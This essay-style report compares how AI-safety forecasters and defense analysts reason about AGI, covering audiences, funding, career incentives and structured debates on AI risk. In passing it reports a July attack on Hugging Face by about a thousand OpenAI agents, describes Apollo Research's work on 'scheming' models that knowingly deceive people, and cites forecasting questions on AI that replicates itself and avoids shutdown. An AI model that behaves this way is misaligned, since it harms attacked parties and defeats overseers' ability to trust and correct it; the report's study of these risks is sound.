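AI-safety forecasters began with a smaller and more technical audience. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like* as a blog post. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the job limited how much he could speculate in public, and a promised sequel about 2027 and later years never appeared. Kokotajlo also held back for his own reasons. When he introduced *AI 2027* to forum readers, he wrote that he had originally meant to continue the earlier post all the way to AGI but "chickened out".

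Staff at AI companies, funders and forum users still read the forecasters closely, and many will follow an argument through its footnotes and appendices. Since *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, the forecasters have also had to write for the general public and politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing on AI risk for senators of both parties on September 16, 2026, with Ajeya Cotra of METR among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

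In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its first priority was being correct and its second was explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Reaching particular powerful groups was "maybe third priority". An intelligence analyst could also put being correct first, but would have to put reaching particular powerful groups ahead of explaining ideas to a wide audience.

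A vivid story with specific dates suits a wide audience. Readers who wouldn't read a paper on instrumental convergence can follow Agent-4 from month to month, and those who disagree with the story can name the month when it stops being plausible. To get readers involved, the project's website also offers to run its tabletop exercise for them and recommends several courses and fellowships, including one at RAND.

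The AI Futures Project writes stories only partly because of its audience. It also uses them to test policy proposals, which would be useful even without readers. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling AGI prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they help. A paper can recommend that the United States and China agree to a pause without explaining who inspects the data centers, what the inspectors find, and what each government does when it suspects the other of cheating, but a story has to include these details. If the author can't write a believable account of what happens next, the proposal probably has a flaw.

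Stories also distort forecasts, because a plot needs a single date for each event. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 18 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 50 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the end of 2029. *AI 2027* explains this difference in a footnote, which many readers evidently missed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

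Forecasters can also lose serious readers by writing dramatically. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, criticizes some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this made a political backlash inevitable. Such measures would restrict his company, but officials who wanted case studies and short papers might well have reacted as he did.

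The essay *AI 2027 as sci-fi* suggests that the plot also influenced the content. It argues that *AI 2027*'s authors assume people could align a superintelligence because the story would be dull if nobody could. If so, writing for a wide audience made the scenario more hopeful than its authors were. But they may simply believe alignment is possible, and readers cannot tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

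### Writers who cross from one audience to the other

A better test is what happens when someone writes for the other group's readers. Four OpenAI employees did this in February 2026 in *AI and International Security*, a paper on relations between states (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). They interviewed senior security figures, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's AI center. Shanahan told them that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

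The paper discusses deterrence, the resources behind national power, and governments' ability to understand their rivals. In one hypothetical example, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on enemies being unable to find these submarines. The example is about a purchase that an official could reconsider, and the AI in it does nothing on its own initiative.

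Pruet and colleagues define international security as peace and stability between states, and they choose not to predict when AI will reach particular abilities. They argue that dates matter little for deciding whether to act, because two years and ten years are both very short compared with the time security institutions need to change. That is a good reason to leave dates out of a paper for defense planners, but it would not satisfy a forecaster who thinks eight more years might be enough to solve alignment. The paper discusses the danger that a state could lose control of its AI mainly when summarizing other people's work.

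The November proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, by contrast, was about whether companies can understand and monitor their own models. The two documents differ in the way they would if each were tailored to its readers, but the difference could also come from their authors having different beliefs.

Kokotajlo gave his blog readers and a Senate subcommittee nearly the same forecast. In an August blog post, he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Six weeks later, in testimony to the subcommittee about "rogue AI", he estimated a 50 percent chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

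The August post had calculated dates from how quickly AI speeds up engineers. For the senators, he replaced that model with a recent event and a familiar institution. He started with the attack on Hugging Face, which about a thousand OpenAI agents had carried out in July, and said that automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger, roughly the size of Agent-4's workforce in *AI 2027*. He added that people who now manage AI workers would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on those AIs to explain what was happening.

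*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a similar translation at the same hearing. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. He described this as a new kind of insider threat. Security officials already know how to limit an insider's access and watch for suspicious behavior, so this description gives them steps they can take. It may also suggest that someone else recruited the model, whereas a scheming model would be working for itself.

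In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

Some people with defense backgrounds also address AI-safety audiences. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, told one such audience that the cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington was a greater threat than any foreign adversary. But his *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) also recommends export controls, deterrence and faster military adoption of AI, which few analysts at a defense think tank would find strange.

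Writers can evidently make bold predictions about AI to defense readers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the Marine Corps' university press, predicts AI beyond human ability within a decade and argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain it.

### Whether the private probabilities differ

Audience can explain why RAND's scenarios have no dates and *AI 2027* has many, but it doesn't explain why people give different probabilities when asked directly. Kokotajlo didn't change his estimate in front of the Senate. That is weak evidence about whether other people adjust theirs, because his forecasts are public, so anyone could have noticed a change, while a little-known analyst could change an estimate unnoticed.

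Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were not writing a memo for a superior. Their median estimate for AI outside human control suggests more concern than most published defense scenarios do, even allowing for the question's broad wording. Writing for officials may therefore make analysts sound less worried than they are. But the respondents' estimates for a catastrophe were still far below Kokotajlo's, so the audience explains little of the disagreement about what happens after control is lost. Some respondents may also have wanted to look sober, since a survey has an audience too.

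Readers can easily misjudge why a writer or speaker left something out. In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, Wright (2026) complains about a podcast on Anthropic's Mythos model with two former Biden administration officials, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer. Neither mentioned an international agreement on AI cyberweapons, and both stressed the American lead. The podcast's host is hawkish on China, so they might have been adapting to their listeners. But both also doubted that international norms would help, much as IST's respondents doubted international coordination, and that doubt explains their silence at least as well. Other analysts may give no probability of losing control of AI because they have never had to estimate it.

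Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with an experiment. They would ask people from both groups who have published AGI scenarios to answer the same precisely worded questions anonymously, then randomly assign each person to write either a two-page brief for the National Security Council or a post for an AI-safety forum. If the audience causes most of the gap, the anonymous answers should be similar, and the texts should vary with the assigned reader rather than the writer's profession. If the anonymous answers differ as much as the published work does, changing the reader should mostly change the vocabulary.

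## Careers, funders and who stays in the field

Careers can affect people's answers even when anonymous questions remove the effect of an audience. Defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters could differ because career rewards change what people believe and because each field selects who enters and stays. Fear of punishment could also change which mistakes people are willing to risk without changing their beliefs.

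### Which mistakes people avoid

Suppose an analyst thinks a disaster has probability p and has to decide whether to warn about it. A warning turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and silence turns out to be a miss with probability p. If C is the cost of each mistake to the analyst, warning has the lower expected cost when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the threshold for a warning:

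p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The threshold for warning is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90 percent if the reverse is true. Two people with these thresholds could both accept the median answer in IST's survey, a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, and only one of them would warn.

These are consequences for the person deciding, which can be very different from the consequences for society. Failing to predict human extinction would be the worst possible miss, but no one would survive to penalize the analyst. For someone who cared only about their career, that miss would not matter and the threshold would be 100 percent. People who warn about extinction must have another motive, such as conscience or a reward for the warning itself.

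Intelligence analysts usually suffer more for missing a foreign threat than for raising a false alarm. A surprise attack leads to hearings and commissions, as the September 11 attacks did, whereas an agency can often explain a false alarm by saying that the enemy changed its plans. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was an exception, a false alarm that helped start a war and damaged the agencies' reputation for years. By contrast, few intelligence analysts are responsible for predicting whether an American company will lose control of its own model, so few would be blamed for missing it, and a false alarm could make them look eccentric. The same analyst might therefore warn about a secret Chinese AGI project that seems 10 percent likely, but about an AI takeover only if it seems 70 or 80 percent likely.

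A think-tank author needs officials' attention and renewed funding. Missing a danger that all their colleagues also missed does little harm to the author's career, but a warning that sounds like science fiction could lose them access to officials. Scenarios without probabilities, like RAND's, are safe to publish because no outcome can prove them wrong. They are also useful for planning, so the format isn't evidence that anyone was protecting themselves.

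AI-safety forecasters publish dates, so their false alarms are easy to catch. Kokotajlo's decision to push back his dates made headlines in January 2026. Within the field, though, complacency is probably more embarrassing than a false alarm. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described people who took short timelines seriously as "looking increasingly correct". Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest funder, so forecasters have reason to care about its opinion.

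Penalties for being wrong can explain why analysts stay silent about AI catastrophe better than they can explain why analysts consider it unlikely. IST's respondents typically put the chance of a mass-casualty AI catastrophe at 1 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, a person would have reason to warn only if the penalty for a miss were at least 19 times the penalty for a false alarm, and at 1 percent it would have to be 99 times. Many analysts who hold such estimates would therefore say little about the danger. But the respondents gave those estimates in a survey, where they would have faced almost no penalty for a false alarm.

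### Who pays defense analysts

The US government is the most important customer for defense analysis and provides most of RAND's income. A sponsor can influence research by choosing the question, even without asking for a particular conclusion. When an office pays for a study of a war over Taiwan, the analysts who write it become experts on Taiwan. If no office pays for work on AI systems that deceive their developers, few analysts will become experts on that.

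Weapons companies also fund think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that Pentagon contractors gave $7 million to the top 75 American foreign policy think tanks in 2024, and foreign governments gave more than $25 million. Of the contractors' money, the Atlantic Council got $2.53 million, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $1.42 million and the Aspen Institute $625,000. The real totals are higher, because about 40 percent of the think tanks disclose no donors. Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025) covered 50 think tanks, 18 of which disclosed nothing, and found $34.7 million from contractors between 2019 and 2023, also about $7 million a year.

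Contractors have an interest in rivalry with China. In *Profits of War*, Hartung and Semler (2025) attribute the industry's continued high revenues after the withdrawal from Afghanistan largely to the military's focus on that rivalry. The idea that AGI is a race between states suits companies that sell to one of those states. Ben Freeman, who directs the Quincy Institute's research on contractors' funding of think tanks, argues that think tanks are less likely to criticize a contractor if they could lose its money. He made a similar complaint to The Intercept (2021) about money from the Pentagon itself.

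It is harder to show that the money changes anyone's conclusions. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found that articles about American military involvement in Ukraine cited contractor-funded think tanks seven times as often as those that refuse such money. But contractors may give to think tanks that are already prominent or already agree with them. The Quincy Institute, which published the study, also has an interest in the result because it campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy. CNAS received more contractor money than any other think tank that discloses its funding except the Atlantic Council, yet it has published advice to take precautions against the worst outcomes of AGI.

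Many analysts also move between government, think tanks and industry. Someone who hopes to join the next administration has reason to avoid writing anything that would sound strange at a confirmation hearing, even if it is correct.

Security clearances mostly restrict what people disclose, not what they think about AI. People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence normally have to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives, so they may publish less. Clearances also make it harder for many AI specialists to enter the defense field. The government rarely grants clearances to foreign citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers, and contractors value people who already have one, which also gives defense specialists a reason to stay.

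### Who pays AI-safety forecasters

AI-safety groups depend much more on a single private funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is about 50 times what contractors openly gave to the top think tanks the year before. That comparison leaves out the much larger sums governments spend on defense research, and much of the AI-safety money pays for laboratory work and computing power.

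Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each major funder gives. Some grants pass through two funders and appear twice, so the totals are approximate.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
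| Nine other funders together | $62 million | $338 million |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

Coefficient's share is falling, but some of the other funders have ties to it or to AI companies. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The OpenAI Foundation, another funder, owns a large part of OpenAI.

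With so few funders, a researcher who loses one has few alternatives. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, which speeds up decisions but makes each person's judgment more important. Some grants are very large. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. Despite this funding, Epoch has reported that leading models fall short of its own employees, which gives little support to the shortest timelines.

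A growing proportion of the money may come from AI companies' shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their planned stock-market listings. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI companies would fall too. Donors who own those shares also have a financial reason to want the companies to succeed, so the groups they fund could face pressure to sound less alarmed.

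Some funders try to limit that pressure. According to Manifund, Coefficient by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, and the Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. These measures deal with a funder's own shares, but a grantee may still have friends at Anthropic or hope to work there.

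### Leaving an AI company

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case of a forecaster acting against a financial incentive. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a Vox investigation, which reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $2 million according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). He estimated that this was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

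OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it, but Gizmodo reported on leaked documents that he and other executives had signed. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, according to a company statement in Windows Central. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end but remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

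He thought refusing would be expensive, so his choice is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The episode also affected whom the public heard from. Former employees who signed could not criticize the company openly, and those who thought the danger was small had little reason to give up a fortune to be able to talk about it.

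Departures can create a difference of opinion between those who stay and those who leave, even if nobody changes their mind. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. In a hypothetical team of 100, half see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and half see a 50 percent chance, for an average of 30 percent. If 40 of the more worried people and 8 of the others leave, the average is about 18 percent among those who stay and 43 percent among those who left. A journalist who interviewed both groups a year later might wrongly conclude that working at the company makes people complacent.

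Some employees who worry about AI safety stay at their companies. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to a political group that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules. They were opposing a network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had announced more than $100 million.

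Other insiders express doubts about AI companies despite having a financial interest in their success. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who said publicly that the leading AI companies are overvalued while holding about $700,000 of OpenAI shares that he could not yet sell. Ho doubts that AI will soon improve itself without human help, because models are bad at choosing experiments and recognizing important results. But he had just started a company to sell training data for that kind of work, so he also had a financial reason to stress what the models can't do.

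### Reputation among people who know each other

In a small field, the people who argue about forecasts may also help decide who gets money. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking program that began in July 2026, expects to give away about $45 million in its first round. According to Manifund, it had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November, including Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a researcher who attacks it in public may later want a grant from the program he advises. Alexander might well support a good critic, but a cautious applicant could still keep quiet.

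Funders also punish some statements openly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The organization that runs its grant process says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. These penalties apply to how people express themselves, so a forecaster could avoid them without changing any probability estimates.

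AI-safety insiders have complained about the field's culture for some time. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an article from the research nonprofit FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI-safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, eight called it too insular, four said its members did not think independently enough, and three said it was too close to the leading AI companies. One thought that many people defer to others without realizing it. Another, Richard Ngo, complained that the field favors people already concerned about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants.

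The interviewees also disagreed a good deal. Seven accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, while two explicitly rejected it. The sample included nobody from MIRI, and everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

The charge that the field is insular is probably less accurate now. Coefficient has given $10 million toward an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults outside organizations, including the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, about contested grants. The complaint that the field is too close to AI companies has become harder to dismiss, because much of the field's funding may soon come from those companies' shares.

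### RAND and the Horizon fellows

Funding linked the two communities in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which quotes Politico. Some employees worried that RAND had become a way to insert the ideas of effective altruism into policy, as a Politico reporter explains in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many prioritize extinction risks.

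Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy also funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through an organization called Horizon. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms, according to Fortune's (2023) summary of the report. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system for AI would entrench the large companies in Open Philanthropy's network.

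The organizations disputed this account. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that Horizon was separate and that the foundation had no say in how it screened, trained or placed fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. RAND had helped with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its spokesperson told Politico that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A critical letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) called RAND's role "outsized" and noted that a spokesperson had described it as providing initial recommendations for some provisions. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

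RAND's later work gives some evidence of how the AI grant affected it. RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative eight months after the grant and has published far more on AGI since then. Philanthropic money may well have made AGI a respectable subject there sooner. But most of RAND's AGI scenarios are still about which states gain power, so the funding did not turn its analysts into AI-safety forecasters. RAND may also have sought the money because some of its leaders already cared about AI risk.

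Some critics accused this network of exaggerating the danger of AI, and others accused it of protecting the companies that were creating that danger. Within effective altruism, a commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited the activist Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause to keep their influence with AI companies. A funder could have all these effects on different grantees, but if the same donor's money can explain both alarm and restraint, analysts should be careful about using either as evidence of the donor's influence.

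### Lindsay's charge, and replies to it

Lindsay, the security scholar who thinks machines cannot supply the judgment that war requires, argues that AI companies profit from excitement about AGI and that the safety rules they call for would help them by making it harder for new competitors to catch up. He says defense contractors and the military offices that buy from them benefit from the fear that China or Russia could win a race to superintelligence. "Grifters amplify the AI prophets in pursuit of AI profits," he writes. On this view, both the defense analysts' and the forecasters' pictures of AGI help companies sell their products.

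In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety groups use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to decide for themselves how much danger society should accept. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Because their objection is about who has the power to decide, it would matter even if the forecasters' probabilities were exactly right.

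Lindsay is right that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, so a reader can ignore their predictions, as Ruth does. But those reasons don't make the predicted outcome less likely, so they don't justify lowering an estimate.

The accusation fits some people better than others. Aschenbrenner's call for an American lead would suit contractors and AI companies, while the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would cost AI companies a great deal. The network that Brockman backs is spending heavily against candidates who want stricter safety rules, so at least some company leaders evidently don't expect those rules to protect their profits.

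Anyone can explain any view by the career interests of the people who hold it. A scholar of human judgment in war has a professional interest in humans continuing to make the judgments. An official who has spent a career on deterrence would lose status if AGI made deterrence obsolete, as would a forecaster who predicted catastrophe if AI turned out to be easy to control. These motives are good reasons to check a person's evidence more carefully, but they can't show that the person is wrong. Lindsay's forecast, like everyone else's, depends on his arguments about what machines can do.

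### Data that could separate incentives from selection

Neither field keeps the records needed to determine how much careers shape views of AGI. Researchers would need people's anonymous estimates as well as their public statements, because career penalties may change only what people say publicly. They would also need to follow the same people for years, including those who leave the field.

| Comparison | If rewards change beliefs | If penalties change public statements | If selection is the cause |
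|---|---|---|---|
| The same people on their first day and five years later | Anonymous estimates move toward the field's usual view | Anonymous estimates stay put, but public statements move | Recruits to the two fields differ from the start, and dissenters leave |
| Applicants who barely won a fellowship and those who barely missed it | Winners' anonymous estimates gradually diverge from the others' | Only winners' public statements diverge | Individuals in both groups change little |
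| Employees before and after they can sell their shares | Anonymous estimates drift once the money is safe | People quickly become franker in public | Individual estimates stay put, though some people leave |

Comparing applicants near the cutoff is useful because they should be similar in other ways, including how worried they were when they applied. The main difficulty is that there are few of them. IST's respondents differed so widely on loss of control that a standard deviation of 30 percentage points is plausible. With 15 fellows and 15 rejected applicants, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 11 points, so researchers could reliably detect only effects well above 20 points. To detect smaller effects, they would have to combine many years of fellowships or persuade large funders to share their rejected applications.

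Defense researchers could compare a think tank's publications before and after a contractor starts or stops funding it, but so many think tanks hide their donors that the sample would be badly incomplete. The planned OpenAI and Anthropic listings may offer a better test. Employees usually can't sell their shares until some months after a listing, so researchers could survey them anonymously before and after they become free to sell. The survey should include everyone who becomes free to sell, because those who actually sell may already have been more pessimistic about the company, and studying only them would bring back the selection problem.

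## What exchanging expertise has changed so far

People who disagree about AGI have been teaching each other for several years through briefings, debates, training and simulated crises. If missing knowledge causes much of the disagreement, these exchanges should have reduced it. The results depend on what people exchange. Briefings mostly pass on facts, debates pass on arguments, and training can improve someone's skill at judging probabilities. In a simulated crisis, an AI researcher might spend a couple of hours playing the role of an official. Researchers have tested the effects of arguments and training fairly carefully, but they have done very little to measure the effects of this kind of experience.

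### Facts

Evidence about the speed of AI progress can change forecasts quickly. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier, partly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Policy specialists respond to the same trend. At a meeting on AGI and global risk described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants said that expert forecasts had shortened over time and that this made early planning more important.

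Participants at that meeting also thought benchmark scores were a poor way to define advanced AI for strategic purposes. They preferred to define it by whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or influence military outcomes. The AI Futures Project already forecasts the automation of AI research, and defense analysts already study military outcomes, so both groups could use a definition like this.

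A fact about timing doesn't necessarily change anyone's view of the danger. METR's estimate led Lifland and colleagues to change their dates but not their view of misaligned AI. People who want to change a view like that usually use arguments.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had AI experts and superforecasters work together and rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but the two groups barely converged. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

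The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7 percent to a set of benchmark results that AI later achieved. The experts' date was closer, but this is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction, because someone who predicts test scores well may still be bad at predicting what goals a powerful AI would have.

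Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never seen the case for AI risk and could not absorb it in a couple of months of discussion while also answering a dozen other questions. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute designed a second study to test these complaints.

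### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" that ran in April and May 2023. In this method, people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* republished the study in 2025.

The researchers recruited 22 people. The eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI-safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

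The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics started by reading a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Participants argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's position. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls and intervened in the forum when the discussion became hostile.

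Everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Median at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **Median at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **Mean at the start** | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| **Mean at the end** | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| **Range at the end** | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

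The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the other group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they had done so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a historical argument, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the estimates would have moved if the participants had only read the news for eight weeks.

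Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing every human is hard and that companies have reasons to be careless. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out one concerned participant's argument that human survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics had argued the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and the two arguments lead to very different starting estimates.

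Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often better understood when each theory applied.

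The skeptics in the AI study were mostly superforecasters, not defense analysts, which limits what the study can show about the two communities in this report. Superforecasters may be unusually reluctant to trust long-range theories because of their success with short-range predictions. IST's respondents typically put the chance of a mass-casualty AI catastrophe at 1 to 5 percent, so many of them may already be closer to the concerned group than the skeptics were. The researchers also chose people who disagreed strongly, and someone in the middle might be easier to persuade. But few analysts could spend 80 hours on such a debate, and an ordinary briefing would leave far less time to persuade them.

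### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds by 2030. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the long-term risk if it happened.

The table gives the median answers to some of these questions. The medians within each row may come from different people, so they are not always exactly consistent with each other.

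| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk by 2100 if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk by 2100 if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
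| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |

Each group cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but would not adjust it if alignment researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people assume a trusted colleague who changes their mind has learned something important. If officials think the same way, a retired general who has become worried about AI may persuade more of them than a better-informed AI researcher would.

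One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, but the expected effect of answering it was small. In a typical pair of participants, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael, Blake was skeptical and put the risk at 0.2 percent, while Yael was concerned and put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly move, Yael's would rise to 30.5 percent, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighting the two results by how likely Blake and Yael thought they were, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one point, mostly because Yael would be less concerned if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

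Part of the reason is that a person who sees a 0.1 percent risk can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of someday putting it at 1 percent. If they did, their estimate should already be higher than 0.1 percent. A confident skeptic therefore has to expect most future evidence to change their estimate only a little, although a surprise could still change it a great deal.

Defense analysts could help most directly with the war question. The concerned group gave a long war between major powers an 11.5 percent chance and thought it would raise the risk to 40 percent, compared with about 19 percent without one. If an analyst persuaded them to accept the skeptics' 2 percent chance of such a war, their overall estimate would fall from about 21 percent to about 19, leaving nearly all of the gap between the two groups in place.

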